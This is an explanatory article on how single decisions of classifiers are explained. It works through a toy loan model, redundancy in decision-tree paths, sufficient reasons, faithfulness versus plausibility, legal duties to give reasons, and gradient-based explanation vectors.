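# Explaining single decisions of black-box classifiers: decision trees, model-agnostic attribution and the evidence on faithfulness

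## What does it mean to explain one decision of a classifier?

The explanation of individual decisions is an area of machine learning research concerned with why a model gave a particular answer for a particular input. The models are mostly classifiers, which are programs that sort things into classes, such as loan applications into approvals and refusals, or chemical compounds into those that cause mutations in DNA and those that do not. A learning algorithm derives the sorting rule from past cases with known answers, and the classifier then applies it to new cases.

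An instance is one input to a classifier, such as a loan application or an image. A feature is a measured property of an instance, such as an applicant's income, a word in a message or a pixel in a picture. Most classifiers use the features to compute a score, which often represents a probability. A threshold then turns the score into a label, such as "approve", which the bank acts on.

### Why the label comes without a reason

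Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, observed that most classifiers deliver the likeliest label for a new instance but no account of which features brought it about; the only exception they allowed was the decision tree, which sorts instances by a chain of simple tests. The support vector machine, one of the accurate methods of that period, is a good place to see where the reason goes missing. Its decision function is

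f(x) = α₁k(x₁, x) + α₂k(x₂, x) + … + αₙk(xₙ, x) + b

Here x is the new instance, x₁ to xₙ are the training examples, k measures how alike two instances are, and the weights α and the constant b are learned in training. The sign of f(x) gives the label. For a loan applicant, the score is a long sum over earlier applicants, in which resembling number 12 might count slightly in favour and resembling number 4,031 slightly against. In the usual nonlinear version, k depends on the distance between two instances, so the applicant's income affects every term of the sum and no term isolates its effect. Anyone with access to the model can print out all the numbers, but they don't give a person a usable reason for the decision.

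Other accurate classifiers are hard to explain for different reasons. A random forest is an ensemble of decision trees that vote on the class. One tree is easy to read, but a majority vote among five hundred trees with different tests is not. A neural network passes the features through many layers of weighted sums, applying a nonlinear function to each sum, and a single weight in a middle layer explains almost nothing about why the last layer produced a high number. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) lists boosted trees, random forests, support vector machines with nonlinear kernels and neural networks as methods that are very accurate but hard to understand. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) disputes that accuracy generally requires such models, but many organisations use them.

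A black box is a model whose outputs people can observe but whose inner workings are secret or too complex to understand. Rudin distinguishes the two cases: a deep neural network is too complicated for any human to comprehend, whereas COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, belongs to a company that does not publish it. In both cases, one can still put in an instance and observe the output. Model-agnostic explanation methods need only these inputs and outputs, so they apply to any classifier, as Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega (2021) explain in *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models*. Model-specific methods use the model's internals, such as the weights of a linear model or the cut-offs in a tree.

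### A loan classifier small enough to read

Real black boxes make poor teaching examples, because nobody can hold an explanation up against the inside of the model. So take an invented lender whose classifier has three yes/no features. I is 1 if the applicant has a high income, D is 1 if the applicant has low debt, and L is 1 if there are no late payments on record; otherwise each is 0. The approval score is

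score = 0.1 + 0.2L + 0.6·I·D

and the lender approves any application with a score of at least 0.5. There are only eight possible kinds of applicant.

| Income (I) | Debt (D) | Late payments (L) | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high (1) | low (1) | none (1) | 0.9 | approve |
| high (1) | low (1) | some (0) | 0.7 | approve |
| high (1) | high (0) | none (1) | 0.3 | refuse |
| high (1) | high (0) | some (0) | 0.1 | refuse |
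| low (0) | low (1) | none (1) | 0.3 | refuse |
| low (0) | low (1) | some (0) | 0.1 | refuse |
| low (0) | high (0) | none (1) | 0.3 | refuse |
| low (0) | high (0) | some (0) | 0.1 | refuse |

We want to explain why the applicant in the top row, who has a high income, low debt and no late payments, gets a score of 0.9. The formula gives every applicant 0.1. For this applicant, it adds 0.2 for the clean payment record and 0.6 for the combination of high income and low debt.

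The score of 0.9 and the approval have different explanations. The payment record changes the score by 0.2 in every pair of rows but never changes the label, which depends only on income and debt.

A popular form of explanation is the attribution, a list of numbers showing how much each feature counted in one prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, stress that this is a narrow form of explanation, since explanations can also be rules, comparable examples or descriptions of what would have had to be different for the prediction to change. Even the loan classifier's formula doesn't determine how to divide the 0.6 between income and debt, because it belongs to them jointly and the applicant would lose all of it by losing either one. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method relies on assumptions to decide such splits, and that an attribution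 has a meaning only relative to those assumptions.

### One instance and the average

Statisticians had methods for finding which features matter to a model overall long before anyone explained single decisions. Baehrens and colleagues call this the ensemble view, where "ensemble" means all the data together, not a committee of models. Explanations of the model's behaviour as a whole are more often called global, and explanations of one instance and perhaps its close neighbours are called local.

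For the loan classifier, the global and local questions have different answers. If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, those with a high income score 0.5 on average and those with a low income 0.2, a difference of 0.3. A clean payment record makes an average difference of only 0.2, so globally, income matters more than late payments. But in the four rows with high debt, the scores are 0.3 and 0.1 whether income is high or low, so income makes no difference for these applicants. A lender who used the global ranking to justify one of their scores would be citing income, which had no effect on it.

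Averages can also hide a feature. If a feature raised the score of half the applicants by 0.3 and lowered that of the other half by 0.3, its average effect would be zero even though it affected every applicant. Baehrens and colleagues mention such cancellation as one reason to look at single instances, and they found a local exception in real chemical data. Their classifier predicted whether a compound causes mutations from the counts of 142 molecular substructures. One of these, the epoxide, is known to be harmful, and its presence raised the predicted probability in almost all the test compounds that were not steroids. In almost all the steroids that contained it, it slightly lowered the probability. Chemists had reported in 1983 that steroids are immune to the epoxide's effect. A global ranking would correctly list epoxides as dangerous but would be misleading for a steroid.

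A person who understands a model completely can explain each of its decisions, as with the loan formula, but a correct explanation of one decision may be useless for the next instance.

### The model's reason and the world's causes

An explanation of a classifier's decision is about the classifier. People often forget this, and the best-known example comes from medicine.

In the mid-1990s a large US project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Caruana and colleagues recount that one system, which produced readable rules, learned the rule that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less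 often than other patients. The project's neural networks were more accurate than the rules but had surely learned the same pattern, along with others that nobody could see, so the team judged them too risky to use on patients and preferred a simpler model.

If an asthmatic patient has a low predicted risk, "the score is low because of the asthma" correctly describes the model, but asthma does not protect against pneumonia. A hospital that acted as if it did would send home the people who most needed a bed. Caruana and colleagues write that the models learned something incorrect, and they recommend models in which an expert can find and repair such a term. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) objects to the repair, arguing that the model correctly estimated who dies under the usual care, but its users wanted to know what would happen if they withheld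 that care, which is a causal question it was never built to answer. That diagnosis seems right to me, but it is still valuable to be able to see the asthma term.

*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) describes a subtler form of the same mistake in business research, where researchers report how a model's prediction varies with a feature as if it were how the actual outcome varies. In the lender's case, "high debt lowers the score" becomes "high debt makes people default". *Null importance* (2026) lists several senses in which a feature can be relevant: it may be associated with the outcome, add information that other features lack, improve the accuracy of predictions, change the output of a particular fitted model, or cause the outcome. A feature can easily be relevant in one sense but not in another. For example, length of employment may well affect whether people repay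 their loans, but it does not affect the loan classifier's output because the classifier's formula does not contain it.

A wrong decision therefore has an explanation, just as a right one does. Baehrens and colleagues emphasize that their account explains the label the model gave, whether or not that label was correct.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

The applicant in the fourth row of the table has a high income, high debt and some late payments, and the lender refuses the loan with a score of 0.1. With no late payments, the same applicant would have scored 0.3 and still been refused. With low debt, the score would have been 0.7. If the lender wrote, "We refused your loan because of your late payments," the explanation would be false, but most people would believe it because lenders are known to dislike late payments. An applicant who trusted it might pay every bill on time for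 a year and then be refused again.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually does, and plausibility is the degree to which it looks right to a person. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized researchers for often confusing the two, and warned that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. The asthma rule is the opposite case, because it described the model correctly but looked absurd to doctors.

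An explanation can reproduce a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model computes them. Rudin imagines a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, without using race. Because both features correlate with race in the data, somebody could build a second, simpler model that uses race and agrees with the first most of the time. Its explanation, "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black", would fit the first model's predictions but misdescribe how it made them. Agreement between the two models' outputs is called fidelity. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) lists fidelity among the desirable properties of an explanation, but Rudin's example suggests that it is not enough.

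Jacovi and Goldberg think people cannot tell whether an explanation reflects how a model works just by looking at it, because anyone who knew the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Checking whether users do better work with explanations doesn't show whether the explanations are accurate either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier with a fraudulent explainer, which highlights random meaningful words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their results would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the classifier worked.

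Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies, so it leaves something out, and Jacovi and Goldberg expect that critics will always find some input on which a given method fails. They prefer to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a particular task or region of inputs. According to the 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, researchers can still assess faithfulness only through indirect tests, whose results may differ from one task or model to another.

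### Who asks, and what they want to know

A developer asks for an explanation in order to repair something. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) lists debugging, choosing features and improving training data among the uses of explanations during development. In the pneumonia data, about 91% of the patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, which meant that nobody had measured it or that staff assumed it was normal. Caruana and colleagues discovered this convention when they looked into an odd curve in their model. A developer who learns that a patient's score depended on "heart rate 0" has learned something about record-keeping. An ugly or partial explanation is often enough for this purpose, because the developer can run further experiments.

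*"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (2022) describes a doctor using a system that warns of possible heart failure. The doctor wants the relevant factors in order of concern, a comparison with other patients, and some idea of how the prognosis would shift if certain factors changed. The last request is closer to a question about causes in the world, which the model's own reasons may not reveal. In *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a doctor starting to use a system asks a global question, for an overview of how it works, and later, when treating a patient, asks a local one, for its reasoning about that patient. Guidotti and colleagues point out that somebody facing an imminent disaster needs a simple explanation, while a loan officer has time to read a longer one.

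The refused applicant wants to know whether the decision was proper and what to do about it. Some questions such people ask have little to do with features. *Information That Matters* (2024), which collected questions from people without AI expertise, emphasizes information about the intention behind a system. Several jurisdictions have laws on the narrower matter of reasons for a decision.

In the United States, a lender must give the principal reasons for refusing credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires these reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender has to say so, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness. Under this rule, faithfulness therefore matters more than plausibility.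 But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and according to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

European law goes further. A mobile telephone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet. The information she later received showed that her credit standing was very good, which the Austrian court took as a clear sign that it did not match the actual profiling. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people in her position have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, so that they can contest the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this right, because neither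 is concise and intelligible enough. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could be appropriate to tell people the extent to which different data would have led to a different result. For the applicant in the fourth row of the table, it would be enough to say that with low debt the score would have been 0.7 and the lender would have approved the loan.

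## Were decision trees the only classifiers that could explain a single decision?

A decision tree classifies an instance by a chain of tests, usually on one feature at a time, and the result of each test determines which test comes next. The loan classifier's labels fit into a tree with only two tests:

- Is income high?
  - No: refuse.
  - Yes: is debt low?
    - Yes: approve.
    - No: refuse.

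The first test is called the root, and the endpoints, which hold the labels, are called leaves. Each applicant follows exactly one path from the root to a leaf. The applicant in the top row of the table has a high income and low debt, so their path ends in approval. The tree doesn't test for late payments because they never affect the label.

An algorithm builds the tree from data. CART, a classic method from 1984, finds the test that best separates the classes in the training examples, splits the examples by that test, and repeats the process within each part. Tests on numerical features use cut-offs, such as "income above 40,000", and the same feature can appear several times on one path.

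As Guidotti and colleagues explain, a path converts directly into an if-then rule. The conditions along the path form the "if" part, and the label in the leaf is the outcome. For the top-row applicant, the rule is "if income is high and debt is low, approve". This rule is true of every applicant who meets the conditions, and it records the tests the program ran. It is also short, since a path with six tests involves at most six features, however many questions the application form has.

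A single path no longer explains the decision when the classifier is a random forest. Suppose that 310 of 500 trees vote to approve an applicant and 190 vote to refuse. Each of the 500 paths explains one tree's vote, but none explains the majority. At ten tests per path, a full account would contain 5,000 tests, many of them on the same few features with slightly different cut-offs. Looking at the trees separately also doesn't reveal which facts about the applicant settled the vote. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) shows that one has to check which combinations of paths are possible, because paths in different trees can occur together only if they do not require conflicting values of the same feature.

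### The claim of 2009 and its exceptions

Baehrens and colleagues claimed in their abstract and introduction that only decision trees could explain single decisions. They repeated the claim in the abstract of the 2010 journal version, but it was wrong if read literally.

Linear models are the plainest exception. They compute

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

so for any instance, the term wᵢxᵢ is what feature i added to the score. No term belongs to two features at once, as 0.6·I·D does in the loan formula. The size of a term depends on where the feature's scale has its zero, but anyone can read it off. Logistic regression converts the same kind of sum into a probability, and its terms add up on the scale of log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of one class divided by that of the other).

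Naive Bayes, another old and simple classifier, multiplies the odds by one factor for each feature. If 60% of the borrowers who repaid had low debt, against 20% of those who defaulted, then low debt multiplies an applicant's odds of repaying by three. The method assumes that features are independent within each class. If they are not, it may count the same evidence twice, but the model still used the factor of three.

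A nearest-neighbour classifier gives an instance the most common label among the most similar past instances. If it refuses a loan, the explanation can be that four of the five most similar borrowers defaulted. This is a kind of reason, but it doesn't single out any features, and Baehrens and colleagues treated nearest neighbours as one of the methods that needed their explanation method.

Rule lists are harder to reconcile with the claim. A rule list is a series of if-then rules in a fixed order, and an instance gets its label from the first rule whose conditions it meets. That rule explains the decision, although for a rule far down the list, the full explanation also includes why none of the earlier rules applied.

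Explanation also has a longer history outside machine learning. In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2018) trace it to expert systems, programs that applied knowledge supplied by human specialists. They cite Swartout's XPLAIN (1983), a system for creating and explaining such programs. Baehrens and colleagues mention work from this tradition, Suermondt's 1992 research on Bayesian networks, which represent the probabilistic links between facts. They concede that his explanations depended on the particular case.

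Baehrens and colleagues' own review of related work also includes the most damaging counterexamples to the claim that only decision trees could explain a single decision. In 2007, Lemaire and Féraud studied single instances by varying one input of a model while holding the others fixed. In 2008, Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko, and separately Štrumbelj and Kononenko, explained individual decisions of nearest-neighbour classifiers, support vector machines and neural networks by leaving features out. Baehrens and colleagues say their own method handles continuous features directly and allows for changes in several features at once. These are reasons to prefer their method, but the earlier methods already explained decisions of classifiers other than trees.

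A narrower claim is true: among nonlinear classifiers learned from data, trees and rule learners were the standard ones that gave a reason in terms of features as part of classifying the instance. The paper opens by discussing automatic nonlinear classification, which excludes linear and logistic models. It also excludes naive Bayes in its simplest form, which is linear in the log-odds when the features are yes/no. The methods of 2007 and 2008 were separate procedures that somebody had to run on a finished model. Rule lists did give reasons as they classified, but they are closely related to trees, since every tree converts into a set of rules. The narrower claim was enough to justify looking for a procedure that would work for the other classifiers.

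### When a path contains too much

Even the narrower claim assumes that a path through the tree is a good explanation, which hardly anyone doubted for a long time. In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman, a co-inventor of CART, gave trees an A+ for interpretability.

But in the tree above, the path for the applicant in the fourth row of the table, who has a high income, high debt and some late payments, is "income is high, debt is high: refuse". Both conditions are true of the applicant, but the high income had nothing to do with the refusal, because the lender refuses everyone with high debt. An applicant given this explanation might even conclude that a high income counted against them.

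A stricter notion of a reason leaves such items out. For an instance v with the label c, a set S of features is sufficient if every possible instance that agrees with v on those features also gets the label c. S is a sufficient reason if, in addition, removing any feature from it would make it insufficient. High debt is the only sufficient reason for refusing the fourth-row applicant. Many papers call a sufficient reason an "abductive explanation".

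A sufficient reason is smallest only in the sense that it contains no unnecessary features, and another sufficient reason for the same decision may be shorter. *ExplAIner* (2026), on a language for asking questions about classifiers, describes a tree that gives the label 1 if the first n features are all 1 or the last p features are all 1. An instance whose features are all 1 has two sufficient reasons, one with n features and the other with p.

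*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) compares decision-tree paths against sufficient reasons. One of its examples is a published tree for tic-tac-toe. The tree tests whether player X holds the centre and each of the four corners, and predicts whether X has won. Of these five squares, X holds only the two right-hand corners on the example board. The path for this board tests all five squares and ends in a predicted win for X.

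Only three paths in the tree end in the opposite prediction. The table shows where the board departs from each of them.

| Path to "X has not won" | Squares where the board differs |
|---|---|
| X lacks centre, top left and bottom right | bottom right |
| X lacks centre and top left, holds bottom right, lacks bottom left and top right | top right |
| X lacks centre, holds top left, lacks bottom left and top right | top left, top right |

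If X holds both right-hand corners, all three paths to any other prediction are ruled out, so the tree must predict a win whatever is on the other squares. These two features are enough to explain the prediction, and the other three on the path are redundant. The explanation is correct about the tree, which had an accuracy of 83%, but holding two corners doesn't guarantee a win in the actual game.

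### Why trees can't avoid it

OSDT, the algorithm that built this tree, searches for the best possible balance between accuracy and size, so poor learning does not explain the problem. Izza and colleagues prove that for some functions every decision tree has it.

Their proof uses the OR function, where the label is 1 if at least one of m yes/no features is 1. Whichever feature a tree tests first, a value of 1 settles the label, while a value of 0 leaves the same problem with one feature fewer. Since this repeats at every test, the tree must be a single long chain. An instance whose only 1 is in the last feature tested passes through all m tests, even though that feature alone is enough to fix the label. With twenty features, its path would list nineteen irrelevant zeros before the feature that determines the label. The argument works for any order of tests, so it applies even to the smallest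 possible tree.

The lender's refusals are the case m = 2, because the lender refuses anyone with a low income or high debt. Testing debt first would give the fourth-row applicant an explanation with no redundant test, "debt is high: refuse". But applicants with low debt and a low income would then get the path "debt is low, income is low: refuse", in which the low debt is redundant. The two reasons for refusal overlap, since some applicants have both a low income and high debt, but each applicant can follow only one path through a tree. The tree therefore needs an extra test to separate the paths, and that test appears in some applicants' explanations. Izza and colleagues show that a tree is free of redundancy only if all its paths are irreducible reasons, which they consider very unlikely in practice.

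### How common redundant paths are

To find out how often this happens, Izza and colleagues trained trees on 67 public datasets with two learning programs. One was Interpretable AI, which is designed to produce readable trees, and they limited its trees to a depth of six. The other was ITI, an older program, which they ran with pruning to keep its trees small. On average, 32.1% of the paths in the Interpretable AI trees and 46.9% of those in the ITI trees contained at least one redundant feature.

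Redundancy varied widely between trees. In a tree that Interpretable AI learned from lending data, 73% of the 23 paths were redundant, and on average a quarter of the features on those paths were unnecessary. A tree for recognising handwritten digits had no redundant paths. On average, redundant paths covered 20.1% of the possible instances for Interpretable AI and 37.7% for ITI. These are shares of all combinations of feature values, many of which may never occur, so they don't measure how many real cases would get an explanation with unnecessary features.

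Published trees also had many redundant paths. In four trees from OSDT and its successor GOSDT, which are both designed to produce small, readable models, 55% to 75% of the paths were redundant. In a tree from BinOCT, another optimal method, 28% were. Izza and colleagues also checked 24 example trees from textbooks, surveys and research papers, and every one contained a redundant path. In the first tree in the 1984 book that introduced CART, two of the four paths were redundant.

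Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretable means having succinct explanations. But most of the textbook trees are only two or three tests deep, so a redundant path contains one unnecessary test and is still easy to read. Length becomes a serious problem in deep trees. One ITI tree for thyroid data had a path of 40 tests where five or six features were enough, although part of the difference arises because ITI can test the same feature repeatedly on one path. In a short path, the greater danger is that a reader, like the fourth-row applicant, will mistake an irrelevant fact for a reason for the decision.

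### Removing the redundancy

Fortunately, the cure is cheap. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva published a first version in *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) and a simpler one in 2022. It starts with all the features on the path fixed at their values and takes them one at a time:

1. Free the feature, so that it may take any value.
2. Go through the tree from the root. At a test on a free feature, follow every branch. At a test on a fixed feature, follow only the branches that agree with the path.
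3. If this leads to a leaf with a different label, the feature was necessary, so fix it again. If every leaf within reach has the original label, leave the feature free.

The features still fixed at the end form a sufficient reason. On the tic-tac-toe board, freeing the centre opens only paths to leaves that predict a win, so the centre is left free. The same is true of the two left-hand corners. Freeing the bottom-right corner opens the first path in the table above, and freeing the top-right corner opens the second, so both of these corners stay fixed.

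One pass through the features is enough, because a feature that was necessary while many others were fixed is still necessary when fewer are. Each feature requires at most one trip through the tree, so the running time is polynomial, growing at most with the size of the tree multiplied by the number of features. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) reaches the same result with a similar one-by-one test. In experiments by Izza and colleagues, removing the redundancy took an average of 0.06 seconds per Interpretable AI tree, while training took an average of 70 seconds per dataset.

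The procedure finds one irreducible reason, which may depend on the order in which it processes the features. Finding the shortest reason is NP-hard even for a single tree, so no known method is fast in every case.

### Different trees for the same decisions

McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* that two trees can classify every possible instance the same way but test features in a different order. A learning algorithm returns one of them more or less arbitrarily, yet the order affects the decision paths and some common measures of feature importance. If one tree tests income first and the other tests debt first, the explanation for an applicant with a low income and high debt would be based on income with the first tree and on debt with the second, even though both trees make the same decision for every applicant.

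McTavish and colleagues counted such duplicates among trees that were nearly as good as the best one for a dataset. For COMPAS data on rearrest, they found an average of 12,785 such trees. After they discarded trivial redundancies, 3,913 remained, and these computed only 2,135 different functions. They remedy this by converting a tree into a short logical formula that does not depend on the order of the tests. For the lender, the formula would be "approve if income is high and debt is low; refuse if income is low or debt is high". The formula also handles missing answers better. If an applicant with high debt leaves the income question blank, the tree that starts with income cannot get past its first test, but the formula still gives a refusal.

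Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, object that finding the shortest formula can take exponential time, and they give polynomial-time methods for the same tasks. They also warn that the simplification may fail to recognise some equivalent trees unless the software makes its choices consistently. Such failures would inflate the count of different functions, so McTavish and colleagues would, if anything, have underestimated the duplication.

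Equivalent trees can run different tests, so we have to decide what an explanation should describe. A path faithfully records the tests the program ran, including the irrelevant ones. A sufficient reason describes the function from inputs to labels, which is the same for all equivalent trees, and it may include features the program never tested. For the applicant with a low income and high debt, "high debt" is a sufficient reason even if the program tested only income. An engineer tracing a fault may need the path, but a refused applicant has little use for the order of the tests.

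Even so, a single sufficient reason can be an incomplete explanation. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) discusses a tree that classifies a patient, Susan, by age, blood type and weight. Being at least 55 with blood type A is sufficient for the decision, and so is being at least 55 and overweight. Someone who heard only the first reason might expect a different blood type to change the result, but it would not, because Susan is overweight. The paper also describes more general reasons, which include other values that would have served equally well, such as blood type B in Susan's case.

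Sufficient reasons have a limit that paths do not. *ReasonX* (2026), which describes a tool for answering questions about a model's decisions, notes that sufficient reasons are defined only for instances with a value for every feature. If we know only that an applicant's debt is low, the lender might approve or refuse, so there is no single label to explain.

Removing redundant features doesn't help when the tree's tests suit the problem badly. Sheh and Monteath give the example of a boundary where two features are equal, as it would be for another lender who approves anyone whose income exceeds their debt. A tree that compares one feature at a time with a cut-off can only approximate this rule with a staircase of small steps. An applicant with an income of 51,800 and a debt of 50,600 might be approved because "income is above 51,000 and debt is at most 51,000". Neither condition is redundant,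 but the explanation doesn't show that the rule simply compares income with debt. Sheh and Monteath consider such a collection of rules as uninformative to a person as the weights of a neural network. A linear model could express the lender's rule as a single condition, that income minus debt is above zero.

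## How can a gradient explain a decision of any classifier?

A random forest or a support vector machine has no single decision path to read. Baehrens and colleagues therefore asked how the predicted probability of a class would change if an instance's features changed slightly. This approach can be applied to any model whose output varies smoothly, however complicated its calculation.

The partial derivative for a feature is the rate at which the probability changes with that feature while the others stay fixed, and the gradient is the list of all partial derivatives. For a classifier with two classes, the explanation vector of an instance x₀ is the gradient of the probability p of the positive class at that instance:

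η(x₀) = ∇p(x₀) = (∂p/∂x₁, ∂p/∂x₂, …, ∂p/∂x_d)

The gradient has one entry per feature. A positive entry means that a slightly higher value would raise the probability, and a negative entry means that it would lower it. The size of the entry is the rate of change, so if an entry is 0.4, adding 0.01 to the feature adds about 0.004 to the probability. Together the entries give the direction in which the probability rises fastest. For an instance already in the positive class, the opposite direction is the quickest way out of that class.

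With more than two classes, Baehrens and colleagues differentiate the probability that the instance does not belong to its assigned class. This reverses the signs, so a positive entry in the gradient means that raising the feature weakens the decision.

The paper's first illustration has two features and a positive class that fills a right-angled triangle. Along each of the two shorter sides, the arrows depend almost entirely on one feature. Both features contribute on the hypotenuse and at the corners. A global ranking would give the two features equal importance, which is correct for the data as a whole but wrong for any instance near one of the shorter sides.

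The loan classifier's yes/no features can't change slightly, but its formula also accepts values between 0 and 1, so we can differentiate it. The partial derivatives are 0.6·D for income, 0.6·I for debt and 0.2 for late payments. For the fourth-row applicant, with a high income, high debt and some late payments, they are 0, 0.6 and 0.2. The gradient gives income no part in the refusal, although the decision path listed it. For the top-row applicant, the derivatives are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2. They add up to 1.4, more than the whole score of 0.9, because they are slopes and do not divide the score among the features.

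### Same weights, different gradients

A classifier with inputs a and b might output the probability p = sigmoid(2a − b), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The gradient of p is p(1 − p) times the weights (2, −1).

| Instance (a, b) | 2a − b | p | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.73 | (0.39, −0.20) |
| (3, 1) | 5 | 0.993 | (0.013, −0.007) |

The model applies the same weights to both instances, but the second gradient is about thirty times smaller than the first because the probability is already close to 1 and can hardly rise further. This effect is called saturation. Feature a still matters to the second instance, since the probability would drop from 0.993 to 0.27 if a fell from 3 to 0. Someone who compared the two explanations might conclude that it barely matters.

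The ratio of the entries is still 2 to −1, so the gradient ranks the features correctly within each instance. But that ranking depends on the units. If a lender records income in euros instead of thousands of euros, the entry for income shrinks by a factor of a thousand. In their flower and chemistry experiments, Baehrens and colleagues rescaled all features by their mean and variance. This makes the entries comparable, but "one unit" then refers to the spread of the data.

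### Classifiers that return only a label

Some classifiers have a probability that one can differentiate exactly. Baehrens and colleagues used one of these, the Gaussian process classifier, for the triangle. At its core is a sum over training examples, Σ αᵢk(x, xᵢ), much like that of the support vector machine. If k(x, xᵢ) = exp(−w‖x − xᵢ‖²), so that similarity falls off with distance, the derivative of the sum for feature j is

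−2w Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ)(xⱼ − xᵢⱼ)

No term of the original sum isolates the effect of an applicant's income, but this derivative collects the effect from all the terms. (The full gradient of the probability also takes the model's uncertainty into account.)

Trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers are harder to explain with a gradient because their labels are constant within regions and jump at the borders. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. A support vector machine computes a number rather than only a label, but with the usual distance-based kernel k, it fades towards zero far from the training data, and its slope points the wrong way on the outer side of a class.

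For such cases Baehrens and colleagues build a smooth imitation of the classifier and differentiate that:

1. Run the classifier g on a set of points x₁ to xₙ and record the labels it gives, whether or not they are true. They used the training points, but one can generate and label as many further points as one likes.
2. Fit a Parzen window model to these labels. It estimates the probability of class c at x as the share of points with that label, with closer points counting more:

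   p̂(c | x) = Σ k(x − xᵢ) over points labelled c / Σ k(x − xᵢ) over all points, where k(z) = exp(−‖z‖²/2σ²)

3. Choose the width σ so that the imitation's likeliest class disagrees with g on as few test points as possible.
4. At the instance z, differentiate the estimated probability of not belonging to the class that g assigned.

With some rearranging, the result is

ζ̂(z) = p̂(1 − p̂)(m_other − m_own)/σ²

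Here p̂ is the estimated probability of the assigned class, m_own is the weighted average of the points with the same label as z, and m_other is the same average over the points with a different label. Points near z get the most weight in both averages. For a refused applicant z, the arrow therefore points from the typical refused applicant near z towards the typical approved one near z. The factor p̂(1 − p̂) also appears in the sigmoid example, so these explanations saturate too.

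The imitation is a surrogate model, a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one. LIME, a later method, also fits a surrogate, but it uses a linear model and gives more weight to points near the instance being explained.

The procedure needs only labels from the classifier, so Baehrens and colleagues could offer it for any classification method. They added that this holds "based on a set of assumptions", which are substantial. The instances to be explained must come from the same distribution as the training data. Distance must also be a sensible measure of similarity, because the procedure depends on which points are near. With many features, most points are far from one another, and Baehrens and colleagues warn that fitting the imitation then requires care.

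Most importantly, the imitation must have the right slopes as well as the right labels, and nothing guarantees that it does. Suppose a classifier with a single feature refuses an applicant at 0 and approves one at 2, and we want to explain why it refuses an applicant at 0.5. The imitation puts the border at 1 whatever the width, so every width agrees equally well with the classifier. But the explanation is 0.39 if the width is 1 and about 0.000004 if it is 0.25.

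Baehrens and colleagues ran into this problem in a test with a support vector machine. The window width that best matched the machine's labels gave useful arrows at the borders between classes but zero vectors inside the classes. They suggest that a larger width may be more useful in practice, because the arrows inside a class then point to the nearest border. At a still larger width, some arrows pointed in the wrong direction. Widening the window explains more instances, but the explanations come from a model that resembles the classifier less.

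Two classifiers that always assign the same labels get the same explanation when it is estimated from those labels. This is an advantage for equivalent decision trees, which can reach the same decisions by different paths. But such an explanation cannot show that a clean payment record adds 0.2 to the loan classifier's score, while the two-test tree that reproduces its labels does not test the payment record at all. It is enough for an applicant who cares only about being approved, but not for a developer who wants to know how the score arises.

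### Flowers, digits and molecules

The first experiment used a set of 150 irises from three species, each described by the length and width of its petals and sepals. Baehrens and colleagues trained a nearest-neighbour classifier on 100 of them to tell Iris versicolor from the other two species, and tested it on the other 50. It classified each flower from the four most similar ones, and got 8% of the test flowers wrong. The best imitation had a width of 0.26 and an error of 3%.

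The explanations relied mainly on the petals. They attributed the label "not versicolor" to smaller petals for Iris setosa and to larger petals for Iris virginica, so a single gradient vector could not have explained the label for both species. People can check this result by looking at the flowers, although the test is easy because the data have only four features and three neat clusters.

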